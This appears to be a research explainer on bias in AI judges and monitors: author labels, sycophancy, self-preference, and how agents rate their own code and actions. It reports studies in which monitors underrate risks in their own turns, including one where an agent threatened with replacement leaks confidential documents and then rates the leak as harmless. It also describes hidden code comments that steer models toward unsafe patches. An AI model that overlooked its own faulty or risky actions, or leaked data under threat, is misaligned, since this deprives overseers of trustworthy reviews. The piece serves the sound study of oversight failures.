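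The labels had small effects on some decisions. When the supplied answer was right, the older models ended up with the right answer 1.5 percentage points more often if the prompt called it their own. When it was wrong, they corrected it about 1.5 points less often if the prompt attributed it to them or to the user than if it gave no source. Naming any source may have made the answer look slightly more trustworthy.

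Satla and Nagaraj offer two explanations for why a label shifts the model's rating but not its decision. The label may affect only how the model expresses its opinion. Or it may also affect how the model chooses an answer, but strong evidence in the question overrides that effect. Harder questions could distinguish the two, because if the second explanation is right, labels should influence corrections more as the evidence gets weaker.

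The two tasks also require different work. To correct an answer, the model has to solve the problem, which gives it a solution to check the answer against. A model that only rates the answer can skip that step. Asking a judge to solve the problem first might therefore reduce the effect of the label, but this experiment did not test that.

The equal correction rates are reassuring for a model that revises its own drafts. They are less so for a judge in an oversight pipeline, where the rating often is the decision because other software compares it with a threshold. For whole-number ratings from 1 to 7, the average rating and the pass rates at each threshold are related exactly:

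average rating = 1 + *P*(rating ≥ 2) + *P*(rating ≥ 3) + … + *P*(rating ≥ 7)

A label that raises the average by 0.105 therefore raises the six pass rates by a total of 10.5 percentage points, or 1.75 points each on average. The pipeline uses only one of the six thresholds, which could account for most of the increase or hardly any of it. By the same arithmetic, the 0.43-point shift for story constraints is an average of about 7 percentage points per threshold.

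In all these experiments, the judge is told who wrote the work. A judge can also infer that it wrote the work itself if the work appears in its own earlier turn in the conversation. Khullar and colleagues found that this cue had a much stronger effect than a statement of authorship.

### "I wrote this"

A user who shares an essay and adds "I wrote this" also gives the model an author cue. The cue suggests which verdict the user hopes for, though it conveys no rank or expertise. Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for a chatbot's tendency to go along with a user's preferences and expectations even when this makes its answers less accurate.

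According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found, in work first released in 2023, that many chatbots reliably gave more positive feedback on items the user was invested in. They also found that people without expertise, and models trained on those people's preferences, often preferred a response that convincingly supported a mistaken user to one that would disappoint the user.

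Users may love a poem someone else wrote or be tired of their own, so an audit needs to separate authorship from opinion. It could present the same text with "I wrote this", "My colleague wrote this" and "I found this online", and combine each with "I like it", "I don't like it" or no opinion. It should ask for a score as well as comments, because a reviewer who learns that the author is present may reasonably phrase criticism more gently. For example, if the user's patch is meant to cap retries at five but the loop still runs for ever, the judge can point this out kindly without doing harm, but approving the patch would be harmful.

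In a more recent automated audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic measured sycophancy more broadly, scoring models for "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition" over about 4,100 simulated investigations per model. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier Claude models. However, the score combines many kinds of flattery, and the audit did not change the supposed author of a text while keeping the text the same, so a model could improve on this measure and still give higher marks to essays that users claim as their own.

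*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) examined how flattering feedback affects writers. Participants revised a draft after feedback from an AI that was objective, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic or left at its baseline. Those with the objective AI added 14.7 words on average, compared with 6.7 for those with the mildly sycophantic one, a statistically significant difference. Writing improved in all four groups, by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a 0-to-5 scale. The final texts did not differ significantly in quality between groups after adjustment for first-draft quality and writing task, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small benefit from franker feedback.

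## Do judges favour their own work when no author is named?

A judge may favour its own work even when no author is named, because the work reflects the judge's own habits, standards and mistakes. Researchers call it self-preference when a judge rates its own output above equally good output by others. Many judges prefer their own answers, but researchers disagree about how much of that preference remains when the answers are equally good, and about what causes it.

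### Recognition and familiarity

One early explanation was that models recognise their own text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model was then shown its own summary beside one by another model or a person, and asked which was better and, separately, which it had written. All three models tended to prefer their own summaries, and GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

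To test whether recognition drives preference, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples to recognise their own summaries. The models' accuracy rose above 90%, and across the trained models, preference for their own summaries increased roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, followed the same trend.

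The paper notes that a correlation does not prove that recognition causes preference. Both questions had the same two-option format, so a model trained to choose its own summary might have kept choosing it when asked about quality. Some verdicts also depended on the order of the summaries. Before any training, GPT-3.5 reversed 58% of its choices when the summaries swapped places, and Llama 2 reversed 89%.

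Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. If the model assigns probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th of *n* tokens, given the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

If a judge gives every token in a sentence a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token 0.25, the perplexity is 4. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model because it was generated from tokens to which the model gave high probabilities.

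The test used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' replies. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the comparisons where they had preferred its own reply, but in only 42.5% of those where they had preferred the other model's. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it could not see the objects around the user, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred GPT-3.5's reply, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

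Wataoka and colleagues then examined six open models and found that four favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did. For most of the six, whether the judge had written the reply made little difference. This fits the familiarity account, but the researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the largest bias. Familiarity also can't be the whole explanation, because one of the four, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured low-perplexity replies but underrated its own.

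### When a judge is right to prefer itself

GPT-4's replies won 1,960 of the 2,238 human comparisons in that test, or 88%. The comparisons they lost were probably closer, so even an impartial judge would agree with people less often on those. A strong model may also favour its own answers because they are better, so an experiment has to separate bias from quality.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used maths problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs because their answers can be checked. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with no names shown and each pair presented in both orders. When only one of the two answers was right, the researchers could tell whether a judge had good reason to prefer its own.

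Strong models usually had good reason to favour their own answers. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own maths answer over a rival's and only one of the two was right, its own was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

These two figures are compatible because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose its own answer is right in 96 of 100 such pairs, and it chooses that answer all 96 times. If it also chooses 3 of its 4 wrong answers, then 96 of its 99 votes for itself are correct. Its overall accuracy looks high, but it misses three of the four errors that a second opinion was supposed to catch.

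Chen and colleagues called the unjustified votes harmful self-preference and found more of it in stronger models, particularly on maths and factual questions. These votes are harmful whatever their cause, but they do not show that the judge favours an answer because the judge wrote it.

### Another model's wrong answer

Suppose a model writes a patch to cap retries at five but resets the counter inside the loop, so the program retries for ever. If the model missed this bug while writing the patch, it may miss it again while reviewing. It might approve another model's patch with the same bug just as readily, in which case its mistake has nothing to do with authorship.

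*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* turns this possibility into a control. For each question on which the judge's answer lost to a better one, the researchers found another model's answer that had also lost. The judge compared each losing answer with the same better answer, and the researchers subtracted:

excess = *P*(vote for own losing answer) − *P*(vote for another model's losing answer)

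If the excess is zero, the judge backs bad answers on that question whoever wrote them. The paper applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and Chen, with results like these:

| Judge | Task | Vote for own losing answer | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Maths | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple choice | 65.4% | +23.3 |
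| Gemma 2 9B | General instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General instructions | 39.1% | +6.8 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Across 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

The paper attributes most of the apparent self-preference that the control removed to uncertainty. When a judge finds a question hard, its votes vary, and some go to its own wrong answer. The entropy of the judge's votes was similar whether the losing answer was its own or another model's, which supports this explanation. However, the control also removes the effect of confident mistakes shared between models, so these could produce the same result.

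Some self-preference remained, especially in the larger Qwen2.5 models. On the multiple-choice questions, the excess rose steadily with model size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. Seven of the 11 judges showed a significant excess on that task, as did all three judges tested on truthfulness, where it was 9 to 12 points. The results were similar, though less precise, when the substitute had to give the same wrong answer as the judge, so the remaining self-preference is not just a judge agreeing with its own conclusion.

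The effect reversed on the news summaries that had led to the recognition account. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' inferior summaries. Each result depends on 59 to 173 cases and on GPT-5's judgement of which summary was better, so the results don't establish a bias against the judges' own work. But the summaries now give the original claim much less support.

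The control may also subtract too much. If a judge favours familiar text and the other model writes much like the judge, the judge will favour that model's losing answer as well as its own. The calculation will then remove a real preference for a style along with the effect of the judge's uncertainty.

### Choosing between equally good answers

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models for self-preference using pairs of equally good answers to 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all the answers, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. On a deliberately difficult sample, this classification matched the verdict of three human experts 79.8% of the time.

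Each judge compared its own answer with an equally good one from another model, once in each order. The researchers measured how often the judge chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge chose a designated answer both times when two other models had written the pair. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a self-preference of −23 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

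The baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences for a style or length, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so the baseline should be about half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a stable verdict, whatever style or length it prefers. This corrects for judges that merely follow the order of the answers, but not for a judge that likes long answers and also writes them. The large positive and negative values are good evidence that judges differ, but they don't show whether the differences come from authorship or from preferences for a style or length.

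In tests without author labels, Chae and colleagues and Popov also found that some judges favoured their own work or that of their model family, while others marked it down.

### Criteria that a program can check

Giving a judge precise criteria might seem to leave less room for taste. In rubric-based grading, the judge goes through a list of requirements, such as "no commas", and decides whether the answer meets each one. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on requirements that a program could verify. They took the requirements that an answer had failed and measured how often the judge wrongly passed it:

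ratio = false passes for the judge's own answers / false passes for unrelated models' answers

Both terms are rates, so a judge that is equally lenient to everyone scores 1. On instructions such as the one about commas, 11 of the 12 judges scored above 1, but only two were significantly above it. On programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.8, gpt-oss-120b scored 6.0 and GPT-5 scored 20.2.

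GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio compares two kinds of rare error. If GPT-5 misread a problem when writing a program, it could misread the problem again when judging whether the program would pass a test. The *Narcissists* control would pair each of GPT-5's failures with another model's failure on the same test, but the ratio does not. Pombal and colleagues report that the preference persists when they control for problem difficulty and judge quality, but those controls might not remove the effect of a weakness specific to one model.

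They also tested judges on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations whose criteria include matters of opinion, such as tone. No program can check these, so the reference was a majority vote of five models. Self-preference shifted models' total scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points, which could change its place in a close ranking. Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with its own answers, wrongly passing them about 30% less often than those of unrelated models.

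On the checkable instructions, judges favoured their own answers much more strongly when they compared two answers directly than when they checked answers against a list. A rubric may therefore reduce self-preference, but it does not remove it.

### Favour within a model family

If familiarity matters, judges should also favour answers from other models in their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). No judge evaluated its own answers. For each of 194 prompts, every judge compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts in total.

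An obvious measure is how much more often a judge supports its own family than the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available votes and the other families an average of 46.0%, which looks like a bias of 16 points. But the other judges also liked Qwen's answers and gave them 54.4%. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared the votes that the same family's answers received from different judges:

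| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Family lift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Yi seemed unbiased on the simpler measure because its weak answers hid the extra support they got from its own judge. The extra support did not shrink when the researchers added human verdicts on quality to the analysis, although the two human raters agreed on only two-thirds of the items.

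The study also supports the familiarity account. A judge's average log-probability per token was −0.69 for its own family's answers and −1.38 for other families' answers, or perplexities of about 2 and 4, as in the earlier example. When the statistical model included this difference, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, leaving a smaller family effect. Awuni and colleagues do not interpret this as proof of cause, since models in the same family may also share criteria for a good answer, which would affect both the wording and the verdict.

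More than half of the verdicts reversed when the answers swapped places. The analysis counted these as ties, which may have hidden some genuine preferences.

Evidence from judges of images and text is similar but weaker. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested. Among models based on Qwen, the judge favoured a related model in nine of 12 pairings. If favour and disfavour were equally likely in each pairing, nine or more would show favour about 7% of the time.

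### What recent judges do

The tests described so far mostly used models from 2025 or earlier. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 620 questions that American doctors had asked at work. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers with no author named. Like Awuni and colleagues, the researchers compared how different judges ranked the same answer.

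Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Converting the published results into average ranks, where 1 is best, gives:

| Model | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank the other judges gave them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
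| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Opus 5 ranked its own answers first almost every time, but the other judges usually ranked them near the top as well. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for its own answers is harder to explain by their quality, because it ranked them close to first when the other judges placed them in the middle. The two Qwen models ranked their own answers among the worst, but still slightly higher than the other judges did.

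GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did, by 0.75 points out of 5, yet ranked them above 94% of competing answers. Scores and ranks can differ in this way because a strict judge may give every answer low marks and still rank its own first.

Removing the scoring criteria hardly changed the average effect (1.26 places). Naming the author of every answer reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions. Ansari and colleagues think this suggests that judges respond more to style, formatting or reasoning habits than to knowing who wrote an answer.

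Names may also have had little effect because the judges could already tell who wrote each text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon identify text from the three biggest AI companies almost perfectly. How well they can name the exact model depends on how long it has been public. These judges are newer than the ones in the medical study, and they may not identify authors while grading even if they can when asked. Even so, hiding the name no longer guarantees that a judge does not know the author's model family.

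A judge can also differ from the rest of a panel for good reasons. The doctors' review of the medical answers was still incomplete, so Sol may sometimes have seen merits that the other judges missed. Judges can also apply different standards. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) compared models trained to have different characters and found that a judge's character changed its scores for identical stories. Judges favoured stories by their own character or model family only slightly, and sharing a family with the author did not help a judge recognise the author's character. In that experiment, a judge's values seem to have affected its scores more than the author's identity did.

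### A test that would separate the explanations

The sceptics and the researchers who report a real bias both reject the raw rate at which a judge votes for itself as a measure of bias, and both find that some judges favour their own work even after corrections. They still disagree, partly about which comparison is right. The *Narcissists* control compares how one judge treats two authors' bad answers, while the medical study compares how different judges treat one author's answer. A mistake that only one model makes would count as self-preference in the medical study, but the *Narcissists* control would mostly remove it if the judge was just as easily fooled by other models' wrong answers.

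One experiment could separate the explanations. It would use questions with checkable answers and an open-weight judge, whose perplexities researchers can calculate. For each question that the judge got wrong, the judge would compare the same correct answer with four wrong ones:

| Wrong answer | Author | Mistake | Perplexity for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The judge | Its own | Low |
| B | Another model | Same as A | Same as A |
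| C | Another model | Same as A | Higher |
| D | Another model | Different | Same as C |

If the judge votes for A more often than for B, the mistake and the familiarity of the text don't fully explain its preference, and self-recognition becomes the leading explanation. A gap between B and C would suggest an effect of familiarity, and a gap between C and D would suggest an effect of mistakes that models share.

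Finding enough examples of B would be hard, because few texts by another model are as predictable to a judge as its own. Researchers could generate many answers to each question and keep the closest matches. This would be worth the effort because the explanations call for different remedies. Disguising an answer's style might stop a judge from recognising it or finding it familiar, but if the judge makes the same mistake as the author, the pipeline needs a judge that does not make it.

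## What happens when models review code and check agents' actions?

A coding agent may miss a bug in review because it made the same mistake when writing the code. It may also miss a bug that it would catch if the code came from someone else. A developer can cause this second failure by accident through the way they lay out the question. Code is a good place to study this failure because tests can often show which verdict was right.

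### The same patch in a different turn

Khullar and colleagues call this second failure self-attribution bias. They had ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate actions in three formats. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appeared in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, a single reply contained both the action and the rating.

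The four main datasets were:

- **Code correctness:** Models wrote patches for real issues from the benchmark SWE-bench and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The benchmark's tests showed which ones worked.
- **Code risk:** The researchers hid comments in the code, written as if by its maintainers, that steered models towards unsafe patches. They kept the patches that followed the comments and asked models to rate the risk or decide on approval.
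- **Computer use:** Models rated the risk of actions in 200 prepared scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails.
- **Confidential email:** An agent threatened with replacement could forward secret documents, and then rated the risk of what it had done.

For code correctness, the paper measures how well the ratings separate working patches from failing ones. It uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simple interpretation. Pick one working patch and one failing patch at random. Then

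AUROC = *P*(the working patch scores higher) + ½ *P*(the scores tie)

A judge that guesses gets an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. If a tie counts as half an error, GPT-5 ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly in the baseline and 11 in 100 in the same-turn format.

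AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of working ones. Adding two points to every rating would have left AUROC unchanged. Flaws that both the writer and the reviewer miss can't explain the fall either, since GPT-5 told the same working and failing patches apart almost perfectly when they came from the user.

The format also affected decisions. The fivefold rise in approvals of unsafe patches came from the code-risk dataset. In the email scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but 0 when the leak was in its own turn. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

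Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated risky code, and found no consistent change in the bias.

The computer-use results are harder to interpret than the code results. The baseline asks about an action that an agent might take, while the other formats ask about one already taken, and a model might judge the two differently regardless of the author. The analysis also leaves out cases in which the model denied having taken the action or substituted a safer one. All the conversations were short, so it is unknown how large the effect would be in an agent's day-long session.

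### Why stored examples can hide the problem

Developers often test a monitor on a stored set of actions by people or other models. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the two self-attributing formats, its AUROC was 0.99, as good as GPT-5's baseline. A developer who saw only that result would conclude that the formats were harmless.

Suppose the developer sends every patch rated below 7 to a human reviewer, because nearly all the faulty patches in the stored test set scored below 7. In use, the agent rates patches it has just written and gives some faulty ones a 7 or 8. Those patches never reach the reviewer, and the test results didn't show this problem.

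Stored examples can even make models look biased against their own work. In a side experiment with fixed essays about ethical dilemmas, seven of ten models judged an essay more harmful on average when it appeared as their own. For Gemma 3 27B, the average difference was 2.4 points. But leniency toward their own work can still appear with stored examples. In the computer-use scenarios, which were all prepared in advance, models underrated the risk of actions placed in their own turns.

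The self-attributing format is tempting because it is easy to build and takes little compute to run. A follow-up question can reuse the computation the model has already done on the conversation, whereas a new conversation has to process the code again.

### Why a sentence might do less than a turn

Khullar and colleagues also kept the patch in the user's message and attributed it to the judge, to another model or to nobody in particular. Each judge's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the 10-point scale. Chae and colleagues, by contrast, found that labeling a set of story constraints as the judge's own raised the set's score.

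The two results may be more similar than they seem. Half a point is 5% of a 10-point scale, and the shift for story constraints was 7% of its scale. The first team compared the effect of a sentence with the much larger effect of a turn, while the second team compared the effect of a sentence with zero.

Any remaining difference has several possible explanations, all untested. A judge can check code for a security hole more easily than it can check a story idea for originality, so a label may have less influence on its judgment of code. The story experiment also used selections that each judge had already rated almost equally, which may have increased the label's influence. The judges were also different models.

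It is also unclear why the turn matters so much. A model trained to be consistent across a conversation may defend what it appears to have done. It may also recognise its own work more readily in its own turn, which would fit with the effect being stronger for actions it really produced. Researchers could test these ideas by leaving the patch in the model's turn and adding a true statement that another model wrote it. If the bias depends on who the judge believes wrote the patch, the statement should remove most of it.

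### Merge or test?

In September 2026, one researcher tested whether the name beside a piece of code affects how models review it. Three open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, had to answer MERGE or TEST for short Python functions, each of which had a clean version and a version with one planted bug. Within each version, only the "submitted_by" line changed.

The prompt set a price on each answer. Testing cost three minutes, and merging a bug cost two hours. Merging without a test is therefore worthwhile only if

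*P*(bug) × 120 minutes < 3 minutes

which means a probability of a bug below 2.5%. A reviewer might reasonably let a submitter's record influence such a close judgement, although the code was short enough to inspect.

The experiment compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two answers, averaged over the clean and buggy versions of 63 functions. Without a name, Qwen's probability of merging was about 0.12 with English instructions, 0.28 with Polish ones and 0.42 with Chinese ones. The labels changed these probabilities by the following amounts:

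| Label | English | Polish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | +0.077 | −0.021 | −0.031 |
| Other developers' models that Qwen recognised | +0.100 | −0.010 | +0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.189 | +0.031 | +0.080 |

A placebo produced about two-fifths of the largest increase, 0.189, so that increase may not all reflect trust in Claude. The placebo's effect changed sign depending on the language, even though the code and the submitter line stayed the same.

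Any name made gpt-oss less likely to choose MERGE. The largest drop, 0.20, came from "an external assistant", a label with no reputation. The model was most lenient towards OpenAI's names and harshest on those of Google's Gemma, which changed 34 of 126 decisions from MERGE to TEST. Qwen trusted its own family less than the other models it recognised.

The reviewers' orderings of the names did not agree, which suggests that the reviewers had not all learned one reputation ranking from the internet. The correlations between reviewers were mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the only clear ones were negative. Each reviewer's own ordering was fairly stable, so noise alone doesn't explain the disagreement. A developer therefore can't correct for a name with one adjustment that works for every reviewer.

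The experiment was small and took about 16 hours of work. Its author personally checked only ten of the 63 functions, and an AI agent screened the rest. The reviewers ran with thinking mode off, and none recognized the newest models' names. A change in probability also may not change the decision. With English instructions, Claude's name raised Qwen's average chance of merging to about 0.31, but a model that always picks its more likely answer would still choose TEST at that level.

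### Experts and beginners in the comments

Programmers can also leave author cues in the code itself, and these remain after the account name is removed. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) added a single comment to solutions from a programming contest. Some comments presented the author as an expert, and others as a beginner ("I'm new to coding"). They used 200 correct and 200 incorrect solutions in each of five programming languages.

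Converting the accuracy figures for Python into approval rates shows how the comments changed the judges' strictness:

| Judge | Correct code: no comment | Expert | Beginner | Incorrect code: no comment | Expert | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 84.6% | 79.6% | 36.9% | 39.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 81.3% | 76.0% | 36.5% | 39.8% | 32.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 63.2% | 53.2% | 19.3% | 18.7% | 13.2% |
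| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% | 46.2% | 49.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% | 15.1% |

The beginner comment usually made a judge approve less code, whether correct or incorrect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected more incorrect Python but also more correct Python. Its approval of correct JavaScript fell even more, from 67.2% to 48.4%. The expert comment had a smaller and less consistent effect. Similarly, in peer review, a lesser-known institution lowered scores more than a famous one raised them.

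A comment that just read "correct code" swayed the judges much more than a claim about the code's author did. It raised Llama 3.1 70B's approval of correct Python by 34 points and of incorrect Python by 25. These judges are now two or more generations old, and newer ones may respond differently.

### Judges that disagree with themselves

Code judges can also change their verdicts when no label changes. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave small judges pairs of answers to programming tasks, one correct and one incorrect, and repeated each question with the same prompt. A judge choosing at random would give the same verdict twice on about 50% of tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did so on 58.6% of code-writing tasks, 65.8% of repair tasks and 50.4% of test-writing tasks.

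The judge also favoured whichever answer came first. On code-writing tasks, it was right 61.0% of the time when the correct answer was first and 44.3% when it was second. Labelling the first answer as coming from "the well-known model AlphaCode2" and the second as coming from an anonymous system made the judge choose the first about 5 points more often on code writing and 6 on repair, averaged over both orders. The labels made almost no difference on test writing. Attributing the first answer to the judge's own model family had no consistent effect, with shifts of about 0, +2 and −4 points.

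Labels can also make an unreliable judge more consistent. With the AlphaCode2 note, the judge's agreement with itself on test writing rose from 50.4% to 56.9%, but its accuracy did not improve. A judge may give repeatable verdicts just because it follows the name each time.

The paper's results for larger models call for caution. Its second judge, Qwen3-4B, returned a usable verdict on only 44% of items. For the third judge, a GPT model, all 33 reported changes in overall accuracy match those for Qwen3-4B to two decimal places. Separate tests of two models would almost never match this closely, so the GPT results shouldn't count as independent evidence unless Zhao and colleagues can explain the match.

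### Deferring to an expert who is wrong

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges still rely on reputation when they can check the work themselves. Four models judged whether an AI agent had completed its task, and could query databases, open files, run code or search the web, depending on the task. The researchers then added a note saying that "a domain expert" had already reviewed the work and reached a confident verdict. The note always contradicted the judge's earlier verdict, which was the majority of three runs.

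This cue concerns the author of a review rather than the author of the work, but the problem is similar, because the judge could check the result itself. Pooling the five datasets gives:

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy if only correct verdicts get a note | Accuracy if every verdict gets a note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
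| gpt-oss-120b | 70.5% | 28% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 72.1% | 24% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 66.8% | 75.1% |

The judge that was most accurate without the note was the least accurate with it. The note affected Sonnet least, but Sonnet had also produced the agent's work in two of the five datasets and may have favoured its own answers there. On the other three, the note overturned 21% of Sonnet's correct verdicts and 40% of Opus's.

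In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without an expert's note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. When given a note in which an expert said the agent had failed, the judge found the same 200 records and acknowledged that the evidence pointed to success. It then wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence", and marked the work as failed.

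Some deference to an expert is reasonable, but not this much. A confidence of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that the agent succeeded. If the expert is right 90% of the time, a report of failure should divide those odds by 9:

99 / 9 = 11, so *P*(success) = 11/12 ≈ 0.92

The judge should still have passed the work. The expert would have to be right more than 99% of the time to outweigh the judge's evidence, assuming the judge's confidence was accurate and the two reviews were independent.

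A panel of three models classified the harmful verdict changes by comparing each judge's runs with and without the note. In about two-thirds of Sonnet's changes and three-quarters of Opus's, the judge reached the right conclusion and then overrode it, as in the database case. The open-weight judges more often stopped checking too soon or invented a fault.

The Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they investigated for longer. Brown and colleagues did not control the length of the investigation, so this does not show that investigating made the judges more deferential. A judge may instead keep checking because it has found evidence against an expert.

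Who made the false claim also mattered. In a separate test, Sonnet marked which kinds of error a failed attempt contained, after a note had asserted that every kind on the list was present. The effect is the share of the previously unmarked errors that the note persuaded it to add:

effect = (errors marked with the note − errors marked without it) / (errors on the list − errors marked without it)

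The figure was 80% when the note came from a domain expert, 69% from a reviewer, 62% from no named source, 54% from an automated checker and 38% from an earlier LLM judge. The notes' wording also varied slightly, so the source may not explain the whole range. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo of equal length. Status thus seems to have strengthened claims but had little effect on its own.

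### How human reviewers compare

Human code reviewers respond to rank too. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code. The named author was either a Level 1 engineer, the most junior grade, or a principal engineer. The description said either that AI had helped generate the code or that it had not.

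The senior title raised a combined rating of the code's quality, readability and security by 0.15 standard deviations, and a rating of the author's competence by 0.18. The effect on the code rating is the clearer bias, because reviewers could inspect the code, while a title is some evidence of competence. Senior reviewers did not favour senior authors noticeably more than junior reviewers did. The title had no detectable effect on the number of comments or on whether reviewers would recommend the author for a job.

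Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on any of the measured ratings. Its estimated effect on competence was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.06. The interval excludes a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues found at a Chinese technology company. That penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves, whereas 98% of the participants at Microsoft used AI to write code.

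However, the title was more prominent than the disclosure. It stayed at the top of the page beside the author's name and photo, while the disclosure was one sentence in the description. The researchers did not check whether each participant had noticed the disclosure, which also described a person using AI as a tool. In an older experiment by Huang and colleagues (2020), the label presented a machine as the sole author, and engineers rejected patches with that label more often than patches labelled as human work.

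Butler and colleagues used their result to estimate how much of a real difference might be bias. In more than two million code reviews at Google, which has also tried hiding authors' names, senior engineers had 0.38 times the odds of strong pushback that junior engineers had. A standard conversion turns this odds ratio into standard deviations:

ln(0.38) × √3 / π ≈ −0.53

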